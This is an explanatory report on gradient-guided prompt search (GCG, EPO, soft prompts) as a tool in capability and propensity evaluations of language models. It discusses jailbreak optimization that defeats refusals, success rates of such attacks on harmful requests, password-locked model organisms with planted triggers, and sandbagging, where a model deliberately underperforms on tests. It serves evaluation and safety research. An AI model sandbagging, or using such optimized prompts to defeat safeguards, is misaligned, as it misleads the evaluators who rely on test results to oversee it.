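# Gradient-guided prompt search as a tool for drawing out hidden capabilities and behaviors in AI evaluations

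## Why might an evaluation miss what a model can do or tends to do?

Gradient-guided prompt search is a family of methods for finding inputs that make a language model behave in a chosen way. A researcher picks a score, such as the probability that the model gives a certain answer, and a program changes the input step by step to raise the score. Developers and governments test language models before release, but their tests can miss a dangerous skill that the questions did not bring out, or a bad tendency that appears only in unusual circumstances. These methods interest safety researchers because they might catch some of what testers overlook when they rely on prompts they thought of themselves.

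### How a language model responds to a prompt

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text it receives, called the prompt, can include a question, instructions, documents, or the record of everything the model has done so far in a long task.

The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities carry more information than the finished reply. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for testing open models, uses them to score nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token of the reply and counts the most probable letter as the answer, even if the model would most likely have refused.

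A model turns each token into a list of numbers, then does a long chain of arithmetic on them using a much larger set of stored numbers called weights. For any score that depends on the output, a computer can work out how much the score would rise or fall if any one of these numbers changed slightly. Together, these rates of change make up the gradient. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them, while prompt search uses the gradient with respect to the input and leaves the weights unchanged.

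### Capability and propensity

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when someone gets it to try. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs one on a simulated corporate network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and the score is the number of steps the model completes. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do, and how often, in given circumstances. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* uses a second set of prompts to measure how readily a model complies with requests for dangerous help in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

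*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international group of scientists, gives a reason to evaluate both capabilities and propensities: capabilities bear on what harm a system could do, and propensities on how likely that harm is. The two also require different evidence. If a model completes the network attack once without being given the solution, it has the capability. If it gives one harmful reply in ten thousand, a tester knows that such replies are possible but still needs to find out how often they occur and under which conditions.

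### The elicitation gap

Elicitation is any procedure meant to make a model show a capability or behavior it already has. The tester might write a clearer prompt, give the model tools or more time, or briefly train it on the task. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model shows in an evaluation and what it would show under the best available elicitation.

An evaluation can miss a capability because its prompts fail to bring it out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself provide the skill. For example, a reasonable prompt for translating single French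 words could tell the model to act as a professional translator, but could not include a French–English dictionary. Success under a reasonable prompt shows that the model has the skill, but failure does not show that it lacks the skill, because some hard-to-find prompt might have worked better. A test result is therefore a lower bound on capability, provided that the model has not simply memorized the answers.

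People who decide whether to release a model need something closer to an upper bound on its capabilities. They want to know that the model cannot do a dangerous thing, or cannot do it well enough to matter. In guidelines for testers, the evaluation organisation METR (2024) gives several reasons for looking beyond the model's current performance: someone may steal the weights and modify the model, large numbers of people will try many approaches, and a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test.

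Better elicitation raises the lower bound on what a model can do. This narrows the gap between "we could not make the model do this" and "nobody will", but cannot close it alone. An evaluator also has to assume that other people will not do much better. METR asks evaluators to endorse roughly that claim, and suggests checking it later by having another team try to beat their scores. In a companion report, METR (2024) also recommends a safety margin for capabilities that later improvements could unlock.

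Past scores give good reason for the margin. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. By August 2024, its scores on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, ranged from 2.7 percent with an early scaffold to 28.3 percent with a later one, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, feeds back results and organizes the work. OpenAI revised GPT-4 during those months, so scaffolding may not account for the whole difference.

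*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) shows that the same model can do much better under a different procedure. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6 percent on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad when independent testers had it write 32 solutions to each problem and choose the best. Huang and Yang instead had it draft a solution, improve it, then repeatedly look for errors under a strict grading prompt and fix them until a solution passed five checks. It solved five of the six problems this way, without web search or code. They attribute the improvement partly to the model's limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens per query, which is too few for a typical Olympiad problem. Each extra step gave the model up to 32,768 more.

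AISI measured such a gap in 2026 by varying how many tokens a model could use per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cybersecurity task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models then available, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

Other tasks show almost no such gap. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared typical published inference budgets with much larger ones for six models. The average gain was only 0.3 percentage points on HealthBench, a medical test, compared with 11.7 on FrontierMath, which tests expert-level mathematics, and 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many subjects. The two large averages are rough because the FrontierMath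 sample had only 12 problems and the models varied widely. In half of the runs, the researchers also told the model whether each answer was correct. This feedback helped considerably on Humanity's Last Exam, but a real user often could not provide it.

A capability score needs a description of how the testers got it. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that without that description, a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration. They found that only 21.2 percent of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on.

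Propensity evaluations have a sampling problem instead. If a model gives a harmful reply to one prompt in a thousand, a test of 520 prompts will more often than not find none. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much this clean result should change the odds a tester assigns to that rate over one half as large. The result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is close to no evidence. When the rates are one in a hundred and one in two hundred, the same result cuts those odds about fourteenfold. Ordinary testing can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about common behaviors but very little about rare ones.

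A procedure that actively looks for the behavior could do far better. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a procedure brings out harm from 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If it fails to bring out harm once, that is as reassuring as about 4,400 clean replies in the one-in-a-thousand case. This advantage depends entirely on the difference between the two percentages. If the procedure also brought out harm from 90 percent of safe models, its result wouldn't help the tester tell which kind of model they have.

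### Four reasons for a gap

The simplest reason is a poor prompt or setup. METR lists cases in which a software fault cuts off the task instructions, or the model submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget unused. METR calls such failures spurious because small fixes remove them and they have little to do with underlying ability. Wording can also have unexpected effects. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A better prompt can fix many of these problems, though some require better tools or more computing time. No prompt fixes a real lack of ability, and METR relies on experience with failed runs to distinguish that from a spurious failure.

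Refusal is a second reason. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may decline to explain something it could explain. Prompts can often get around this. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, states that testers had found a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, for every system they had examined. With these jailbreaks, models gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would. Testers therefore need to get past refusals when they evaluate capability. In a propensity evaluation, refusal is often the behavior they want to measure, and a prompt built to defeat it would test something else.

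A model may also behave differently only in a context that testers never try. The input condition that sets off a hidden behavior is called its trigger. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when the request came in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system's release. If a trigger fits into a prompt, a prompt that contains it will reveal the behavior, but testers have to find it among an enormous number of possible inputs without knowing what it looks like. Automatic search has the most obvious appeal in this case.

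The last reason is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation despite having the capability. Here too, whether models can do it and whether they tend to are separate questions. AISI confirmed that models can sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly. When its researchers used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests, they found no model reasoning openly about an intention to underperform. That result covers models released up to October 2025, and the monitor would miss a model that did not write its intention down.

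A better prompt could in principle fix sandbagging if the model holds back because something in the input marks it as a test. Removing that mark, or giving the model a reason to try, should restore its performance, but the evaluator does not know what the mark is. A model might also hold back whenever a task looks dangerous, however the prompt presents it, and an evaluator cannot make a dangerous-capability task look harmless without changing the task.

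### What users could draw out, and what inputs might unlock

How much elicitation is enough depends on what the evaluator wants to bound. Joshua Clymer distinguishes two purposes in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from Redwood Research, which studies how to manage untrustworthy AI systems. Human-bounding elicitation establishes an upper limit on what people could get out of a model by prompting it, building scaffolds or training it further. Generalization-bounding elicitation establishes an upper limit on what the model might do if an input in deployment unlocks dangerous behavior, whether or not anyone intended it.

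Both bounds rely on a substitute. For the human bound, a team of testers stands in for the people who might misuse the model, and the evaluator has to show that the team is at least as capable as those people. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the likely lone-wolf terrorists. The evaluator mostly compares labor and skill. This comparison is harder when the weights are public, because no team can stand in for the whole research community as its methods improve.

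For the other bound, the stand-in is a version of the model that behaves at least as dangerously as the real one might in deployment. Clymer thinks this bound is harder to assess. An evaluator who relies on prompting would have to list the ways a model might underperform, argue that training it to be helpful on every request has removed most of them, and argue that the rest are unlikely. Sandbagging is especially hard to rule out because a model might do it only on the few tasks that matter most strategically, where ordinary training would seldom correct it.

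A prompt search could help an evaluator assess misuse or learn what deployment inputs might unlock, but what counts as a useful result depends on the purpose. For misuse, a nonsense string that unlocks a dangerous skill counts, because an attacker could paste it in. For deployment, the evaluator also has to ask whether anything like that string, or anything with the same effect, would ever appear in deployment.

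### Why most of the evidence comes from planted behaviors

To test whether an elicitation method works, researchers need models whose hidden capabilities or behaviors they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues write that only a few natural elicitation failures are known, and *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) adds that when misbehavior occurs naturally, the truth about the model is often unknown. Researchers therefore create model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behavior so that detection methods can be tried on them.

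A password-locked model is a model organism that shows a capability only when a set phrase is in the prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues make one by training a model on example answers that come from a strong model when the prompt contains the password and from a much weaker model when it doesn't. In their coding experiments, a model with 7 billion weights learned to program about as badly as one with 1 billion unless the prompt contained the password. The password triggers competence, much as the trigger for a backdoor in computer security sets off misbehavior. Because the researchers can measure the model's performance with and without the password, they can calculate how much of the hidden skill a method recovers without it.

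The main weakness of this evidence is that a planted behavior may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. It may be easier because training on one fixed phrase separates the inputs that trigger the behavior from those that don't more sharply than would happen by accident. It may be harder because a password can be arbitrary, while a natural trigger is probably related to the behavior in a way a tester could guess. Researchers can also deliberately make a planted behavior harder to find. According to *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with planted behaviors for comparing detection methods, models that confess freely when asked are trivial to detect and poorly represent concealed misbehavior.

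How researchers plant a behavior affects how easily it can be drawn out. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared standard password-locked models with model organisms they made using a technique called circuit-breaking. Prompting recovered the hidden skill of both kinds on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task it failed with the circuit-broken models. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an automated auditor tried to discover biases that researchers had planted in medical models. When it had no access to the models' internals, its success correlated with how often a model put its bias into words (0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The effects of other qualities depended on the bias. Models with a planted gender bias revealed less if they had kept more of the original model's conversational quality, while models with a planted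 race bias revealed more if they were more accurate in their medical domain. So no simple correction converts a success rate on planted behaviors into one for natural behaviors.

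## How does gradient-guided prompt search work, and how good is the search?

An evaluator who suspects that some prompt would bring out a behavior can turn the suspicion into a maximization problem. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, write the quantity to maximize as:

J(z) = E[U(Y)]

Here z is the prompt, Y is the model's continuation, and U assigns a number to every possible continuation. E is the expected value, or long-run average, which is needed because the model can answer the same prompt in many ways. The elicitation problem is to find the allowed prompt with the highest J(z).

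If U is 1 for a reply in French and 0 for any other reply, J(z) is the probability that prompt z gets a French reply. U could instead be 1 for a correct solution to a task in a capability evaluation, or for a lie in a propensity evaluation. The highest J(z) is more useful to a capability evaluator than to a propensity evaluator, who also needs to know how often the model lies on the prompts it receives in use.

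There are too many possible prompts to try them all. Llama 2, an open model from 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives about 10^90 different 20-token prompts. The method that adjusts weights in training does not work directly either, because it relies on tiny changes. The program cannot move a token a thousandth of the way from "dog" to "cat", so it must either keep the token or replace it.

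The score still has a gradient with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Gradient-guided search uses this gradient as a hint about which replacements to try. It therefore requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, activations and gradients as well as its outputs.

*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), which presents a software toolkit with one interface for many search methods, lists other ways to find prompts. People can write them by hand, language models can propose and revise them, and models can be specially trained to write them. Some search programs also work without gradients, trying changes and using only the score. Compared with a specially trained model, a search over tokens needs no long setup and adapts easily to a new score.

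### One step of the search

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is the standard search for hard prompts, which are made of real tokens that can be written out as text. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a way to defeat refusals. The researcher chooses a target text and marks which prompt tokens the search can change. A prompt's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model's reply begins with the target. That probability is the chance of the first target token given the prompt, times the chance of the second given the prompt and the first, and so on.

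Each step then goes as follows, with the settings that Zou and colleagues used for 20 changeable tokens:

1. The program runs the model on the current prompt and computes the gradient. From this it gets an estimate, for every changeable position and every token in the vocabulary, of how the score would change if that token stood there.
2. At each position, it keeps the 256 tokens with the best estimates.
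3. It draws 512 swaps at random from this pool. Each swap gives a candidate prompt that differs from the current one in a single token.
4. It runs the model on all 512 candidates and computes their true scores.
5. The candidate with the best true score becomes the current prompt.

"Coordinate" means changing one position at a time, and "greedy" means taking the best immediate result. The program compares the candidates only with one another, so the new prompt can be worse than the old one if none of the 512 is an improvement. Hard prompts also have to keep the same tokens when software converts them to text and back. GCG normally discards sequences that don't, according to *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025).

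The estimate in the first step assumes that the score changes linearly with the token's embedding. Let e be the embedding of the current token, e′ the embedding of its replacement, and g the gradient of the score with respect to e. The predicted change is (e′ − e) · g, which means multiplying the matching entries of e′ − e and g and adding up the results. This first-order estimate is accurate for small changes in the embedding, but swapping one token for another can be a large change.

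A made-up example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a researcher wants a model to greet people in French. The prompt is "Greet me" followed by one changeable token, currently "now". The score is the model's logit for "Bonjour" minus its logit for "Hello", so a positive score means "Bonjour" is more likely than "Hello". For simplicity, let each token's embedding be a single number x, and let the true score be −0.5 + 2x − x². The token "now" has x = 0, where the slope of the score is 2.

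| Token | x | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| now | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| merci | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| croissant | 3 | 5.5 | −3.5 |

The estimate ranks "croissant" first, but that word would make the French greeting much less likely, so choosing by the estimate alone would make the prompt worse. "Merci" would work. Computing the true scores, as GCG does, would show this, but only if "merci" was among the candidates.

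In real models the estimate is often this unreliable. *Faster-GCG* (2024) compares the predicted and true rankings of the 64 tokens with the best estimates, at ten points during a search. The agreement was 0.044, on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is perfect. Penalizing tokens whose embeddings were far from the current token's raised it to 0.285, which is consistent with distance being part of the problem. Because the test covered only tokens the gradient had already ranked above the rest of the vocabulary, it shows that the gradient can hardly order its top candidates, not that it picks them no better than chance.

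*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested this more broadly on a harmless task, searching for short prompts that strongly activate chosen features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Among the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates, helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranking, but the largest gains were concentrated near the top. Among tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, the better-ranked ones did yield more improvements. The gradient also systematically undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. It therefore narrows the candidates somewhat, but the selection depends mostly on the true evaluations. *GlitchMiner* (2024) similarly attributes the large batches of candidates in GCG and its predecessor AutoPrompt to the need to offset poor estimates.

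### From AutoPrompt to GCG

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) already used this routine. It picks one position in the prompt, ranks the possible replacements by gradient, runs the model on the top 10 or 100, and keeps the best. The researchers wanted to find out what models with 110 million and 355 million weights had learned, without training them further. Critics later questioned whether such prompts draw out knowledge or supply it.

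AutoPrompt requires the right answers in advance, but an auditor may know only what kind of output to look for. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) therefore search for the prompt and the output together. In one of their examples, the score is higher when the prompt is in French, the output is in English, and the model is likely to continue the prompt with that output. Their algorithm, ARCA, goes through the tokens of both texts and changes them one at a time. With GPT-2, it found a string of French words that the model continued with "is of the poor".

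The auditor wants the output that the model would actually give, which here means the most probable token at every point. As the prompt changes, that output stays the same for a while and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. ARCA instead uses the logarithm of the output's probability, which changes smoothly. If the whole output has a probability above one half, each of its tokens must be more probable than all the alternatives combined, so the model is certain to give that output when it always takes the most probable token. Jones and colleagues found that the model often gives the output at much lower probabilities too. To improve its estimates, ARCA averages the gradients at several random tokens instead of using only the current token.

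GCG resembles AutoPrompt and differs mainly in drawing candidates from all positions at once, whereas AutoPrompt picks one position before testing. Zou and colleagues tested how often each method could make a model produce an exact text, giving both the same number of model evaluations. GCG succeeded with 88 percent of the texts on Vicuna-7B and 57 percent on Llama-2-7B-Chat, while AutoPrompt succeeded with 25 and 3 percent.

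### What a run costs

A prompt with 20 changeable positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps. GCG tests 512 of these in each step, less than 0.1%. Over the 500 steps that Zou and colleagues allowed, it computes 500 gradients and runs the model on 256,000 candidates, and running the candidates takes nearly all of the compute.

Each of these evaluations takes fairly little compute because the target is fixed. The model can process the prompt and the target together in one pass, which gives the probability of every target token, instead of writing a reply one token at a time. Short prompts make this faster still. Cardoso and colleagues' searches took about 80 seconds each on one graphics processor. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports that optimizing a 12-token prompt for a model with 12 billion weights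 took about 200 seconds on one processor.

The search takes more compute with larger models, longer text and more attempts. Tuning the method adds to this. Shin and colleagues spent two days on eight GPUs trying several AutoPrompt settings for one task, judging whether film reviews were positive, even though their models were tiny by later standards.

### Making the prompt read naturally

Nothing in GCG's score favors sensible text, and its prompts are usually gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and pieces of words. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, or EPO, which Thompson and colleagues introduced, also rewards fluency, meaning how natural the prompt reads. It measures this by how predictable a language model finds the text. The score becomes:

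L(z) = f(z) − λ × (average cross-entropy of z)

Here f(z) is whatever the researcher wants to maximize. Cross-entropy measures how surprising each token is given the ones before it, so a low average means fluent text. The weight λ sets how much fluency matters. When λ is zero and the program keeps only one prompt, EPO is the same as GCG.

The right value of λ is hard to guess in advance, so EPO uses several. Thompson and colleagues used eight values between 0.1 and 10 and kept one prompt for each. In every round, EPO makes 32 variants of each prompt by swapping a single token, using the gradient to help choose the swaps, as in GCG. For each value of λ, it then selects the best of all 256 variants. A variant of a gibberish prompt can therefore replace a fluent prompt, and vice versa. Every 30 rounds, EPO discards all but one prompt and rebuilds the set, because the search tends to get stuck.

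The result is a trade-off curve. Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that would make Pythia-12B continue with "grand" but did not contain the word. The table shows some of the prompts on their curve. Perplexity is another way to express cross-entropy, and lower values mean more fluent text. The lead is the raw score of "grand" minus that of the next most likely token.

| Perplexity | Lead of "grand" | Prompt |
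|---|---|---|
| 47 | −2.25 | Community Center and Northwinds ISD, speaks during the |
| 115 | 3.48 | Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its |
| 411 | 4.50 | Building Center retailer Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its |
| 1,481 | 4.87 | Care Store of Broad Fair Holdings Kona, speaks during its |

A reader can guess how the second prompt works, because the sentence seems to be leading up to "grand opening". The prompt's perplexity is within one standard deviation of the average for short passages in the Pile, a large collection of training text. Fairly ordinary text can therefore achieve most of the possible gain. The last prompt is much less fluent and adds only a small further increase.

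Favoring fluent prompts can weaken the search much more than this. Cardoso and colleagues added the same kind of penalty to GCG on a set of mostly difficult features and found that the search was consistently less successful at larger values of λ. A moderate penalty also did not make the prompts easier for human raters to interpret. Plain GCG reached a higher activation than EPO on 63 percent of 486 features. The setup favored GCG, because GCG optimized six prompts independently and counted the best, while much of EPO's search went into near-copies at different levels of fluency.

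### Prompts that are not text

A soft prompt is a set of trained vectors that go into the model where token embeddings would go, and they need not correspond to any text. Unlike discrete tokens, these vectors can change by tiny amounts, so ordinary gradient training works on them. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put such vectors in front of each input and trained them on labeled examples while leaving the model's weights unchanged. For their largest model, with 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five vectors contained only 20,480 numbers.

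These few numbers can have a large effect. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, soft prompts did worse than training all the weights when the model was small, but matched it at 11 billion weights. At that size, even a soft prompt of a single vector gave strong results.

Every hard prompt is also a possible soft prompt, because the embedding of a real token is one of the values a vector can take. The best soft prompt of a given length is therefore at least as good as the best hard prompt of that length. This may suit a capability evaluator, who wants to find out how much the model could do. But someone who can only send text to a model cannot use a soft prompt, and converting one into text often ruins it. Thompson and colleagues note that replacing each optimized vector with the nearest real token can lose much of the effect. In Zou and colleagues' test with exact target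 texts, the two methods that optimized continuous values and converted them to tokens never succeeded.

### Choosing what to maximize

A search optimizes the score the researcher chose, which seldom captures exactly the behavior of interest. The simplest score is based on a fixed target text. Zou and colleagues use only the opening of a compliant reply as the target and rely on the model to continue in the same way. They give two reasons not to use a complete answer: many other answers would do equally well, and a prompt fitted to one answer would be useless for other requests. The opening must not be too short, because if the target were a single agreeable word, a prompt could produce it by changing the subject and asking for a joke.

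Target texts suit behaviors that show in the first few words, such as refusal, but not hard problems. An evaluator who already has the solution can make it the target, but then the search may find a prompt that reveals the solution. Thompson and colleagues saw this on a small scale. The search often filled the prompt with repetitions of the target word until they banned the word and its variations.

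A second option is the difference between two tokens' scores, which suits any choice between two answers, such as "yes" and "no" or the right and wrong letters in a multiple-choice test. In one task from *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tasks for such methods, the search rewrites one sentence of a story so that a different word becomes the likely ending. In one story, economists judge a politician's healthcare plan to be either "sound" or "rash", and the search was supposed to make "rash" more likely. It did so by adding a nonsensical sentence about fever and headache, which made "rash" mean a skin condition rather than describe a reckless plan.

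Researchers can also search for prompts that maximize the activity of a feature inside the model. This requires no target text, but they must already know which feature is related to the behavior, and that feature may also respond to several unrelated things. Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example". Using the search, they found that the misspelling "exmaple" also activates it, without having to scan a large body of text. At lower levels of activity, the same neuron responded to many prompts that had nothing to do with examples.

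Researchers can fine-tune a copy of the model to show the behavior, then search for prompts that make the original model respond like the copy. *FLRT* (2024) includes a score that rewards a prompt for making the original model's output probabilities match the copy's. This gives the search much more guidance than a few words of target text, but it requires training the copy first.

### Long tasks, reasoning and tools

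All of these scores work best for short outputs. The formal objective is an average over everything the model might write, which soon becomes impossible to compute exactly as the number of possible outputs grows. Baker and colleagues could compute it because their models had a vocabulary of two tokens and wrote only four tokens, so there were 16 possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there would be about 10^18 continuations of the same length.

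An evaluator can sample some continuations instead, but each candidate then takes far more compute to test. If a reply takes 10,000 tokens and the search tests 256,000 candidates, as GCG does in a full run, sampling one reply per candidate means generating 2.56 billion tokens. One reply is also far too few to compare candidates. To reliably tell a prompt that succeeds 1 percent of the time from one that succeeds 2 percent of the time, an evaluator needs more than two thousand replies to each.

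A fixed target gives the search a signal even when successes are too rare to appear in samples. If a token swap raises the target's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, GCG can measure the improvement and build on it. Sampling would show no successes before or after the swap, so the search would have no guidance until it happened upon a prompt that already worked fairly often. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* proposes an objective based on the distribution of the model's responses and their meaning instead of one fixed text. This is closer to the formal objective, but such a method still has to obtain responses that contain some useful signal.

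The search is also harder with models that reason before they answer, because the probability of the final answer depends on reasoning that may be thousands of tokens long. If the program scores the answer directly after the prompt, it measures how the model behaves without reasoning. The program can insert a fixed piece of reasoning before the answer, but then the score doesn't account for how changing the prompt would change the reasoning.

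Tool calls also interrupt the gradient. When a model runs a command or opens a web page, outside software produces the next text, and the gradient does not normally pass through that software. The output depends on the model's action, so a fixed transcript is no longer correct once the model acts differently. An evaluator could search for a change to a recorded transcript that makes a particular next action more likely. This might help in a propensity evaluation that depends on a single decision, such as whether to delete a log file. It would help little with AISI's simulated network attack, where the capability is completing 32 steps in a row.

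The position of the changed token also affects how much compute the search needs. A program can reuse the model's computations for all text before that token, but must redo those for the text after it. Changing an instruction at the start of a long task therefore takes much more compute per candidate than changing the last sentence.

### How close the search comes to the best prompt

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested GCG on three open models with a standard set of harmful requests, repeating each search ten times. GPT-4o judged whether the replies were harmful. The success rate was 62.6 percent on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9 percent on LLaMA-3.2-1B and 4.0 percent on GPT-OSS-20B. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. On requests for harmful code, the rate on GPT-OSS-20B was 12.3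 percent.

Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger models' more complicated relationship between input and score, which gives a greedy search more places to get stuck. Their experiment can't rule out other explanations. The three models come from different developers, who trained them differently, and the largest one reasons before it answers. The searches were also small, with 100 candidates tested in each of 200 steps. The total of 20,000 is about a thirteenth of the number in Zou and colleagues' runs. The result supports the narrower conclusion that a low-compute GCG run that works well on a very small model may achieve almost nothing on a larger and more recent one.

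In the same experiment, the success rate depended heavily on how success was defined. Many studies count an attack as successful if the reply contains no stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry". By this standard, GCG succeeded 93.3 percent of the time on the smallest model, compared with 62.6 percent when GPT-4o judged the replies. A reply can contain no refusal phrase and still be useless or harmless. The phrase test failed almost completely on GPT-OSS-20B, because the model rarely used such phrases in its reasoning. Even GPT-4o's standard would be too loose for a capability evaluation, since a harmful answer can still be wrong.

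GCG's results also vary widely between runs. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO, which uses the same kind of swap, 60 times on the "for example" neuron with different random starting prompts. The highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. The neuron's preference for example-related phrases only became clear above about 5, so a researcher who ran the search once and ended at 2.4 could have missed what the neuron mainly responds to. Results still varied widely when Cardoso and colleagues held the starting prompt fixed. The best and worst typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation they had on record from ordinary text.

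One reason is that the search changes only one token at a time. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a two-token word. Changing either token alone produces a non-word, which lowers fluency and may not help the main score, so the search rejects both changes even though making them together would be an improvement. Graham and colleagues modified EPO to allow larger jumps. In one version, another language model occasionally rewrites the prompts.

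Gradient search is also not always the best tool. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with scanning 100 million tokens of the Pile for text that pushed the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. EPO won easily when any prompt was allowed, but scanning did slightly better when only EPO's reasonably fluent prompts were considered. Cardoso and colleagues tested a gradient-free method that builds prompts from the model's own likely next tokens. It beat GCG on 44 percent of features, mostly in the model's later layers. Their own method, which combines the two approaches, beat GCG on 70 percent.

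Researchers rarely know the best possible prompt, so they can't tell how far a search has fallen short. Baker and colleagues' tiny models are an exception. The team trained some of them on sequences of zeros and ones from imaginary coins, each with a different bias. To predict the next token, such a model has to infer the coin's bias from the tokens so far. A prompt of mostly ones leads it to expect more ones. The team trained other models on sequences in which each token depends on the previous one.

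Their method, Posterior Prefix Tuning, uses this structure. It first samples 5,000 long sequences from the model without a prompt to estimate the probabilities the model assigns to different kinds of source. It then calculates which prompt would shift those probabilities toward sources whose output scores well. After the initial sampling, the search never runs the model again, whereas GCG runs it at every step. The method can also reuse the same samples for any number of scores.

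GCG and Posterior Prefix Tuning each did better in some tests. With six-token prompts there are only 64 possibilities, so Baker and colleagues could check them all. For one kind of score, both methods found the best prompt on the coin models. On the models with dependent tokens, GCG's prompts ranked on average between 5th and 16th of the 64, depending on the exact target, while those from Posterior Prefix Tuning mostly ranked between 1st and 3rd. With 50-token prompts, GCG could do better. When the aim was a sequence of correctly balanced brackets, its prompts worked 61 percent of the time on the models with dependent tokens, compared with about 2 percent for those from Posterior Prefix Tuning.

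Posterior Prefix Tuning needs a simple description of the model's expectations, which nobody has for a real language model, so these results do not show which approach would be better in practice. But if GCG can miss the best of 64 prompts, its failure to find a good prompt among 10^90 is weak evidence that none exists.

Searches on larger models can also miss solutions that should exist. *Claudini* (2026) describes a test in which a search must find 15 tokens that make a model output 10 random ones. A solution should exist, since a prompt can just tell the model to repeat the text, but nearly all the searches failed to find one. New algorithms designed by AI agents had about a tenth of the error, as the test measures it, of the best existing algorithms after tuning. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave 14 search methods the same amount of compute and found that some little-used ones beat the usual defaults.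 An evaluator who stopped after a failed run with the default method would have underestimated what a search could find.

A failed search is somewhat more informative when the evaluator has used more runs, a larger budget and several different algorithms. To judge how informative it is, the evaluator needs to know how often the search succeeds when a model has the behavior, as in Kaur's calculation. Measuring that rate requires running the same search, with the same score and budget, on comparable models known to have the behavior.

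## Can optimized prompts bring out capabilities that ordinary prompts miss?

Optimized prompts have raised models' scores on school mathematics, office paperwork and questions about dangerous biology. On ordinary tasks, the best-documented gains came from optimizers that use no gradients, and some of those gains came only from getting the model to put its answer in the expected format. Gradient-guided search is more useful when something prevents a model from using its knowledge, but its success in those cases has depended heavily on which score researchers chose to maximize.

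### Better prompts for ordinary tests

A benchmark usually gives every model the same prompt, which may suit some models better than others. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) tuned the prompt separately for each of five anonymized models from 2024. They used three public benchmarks and five sets of business tasks, such as extracting data from delivery notes.

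The main optimizer, TextGrad, has GPT-4o criticize a prompt and suggest better wording. It keeps a new prompt only if the model scores higher with it on a separate set of validation questions. Despite its name, TextGrad uses written feedback instead of computing gradients, so it also works on models whose weights are secret.

The new prompts changed the models' rankings considerably. The average agreement between the rankings before and after was 0.23, where 1 means identical, 0 means unrelated and −1 means reversed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an open model with 8 billion weights improved from 81.3 to 93.0 percent and moved from a tie for third place to first. A closed model's score for extracting data from delivery notes rose from 24.6 to 73.1 percent. Scores on other tasks hardly changed, and a few fell.

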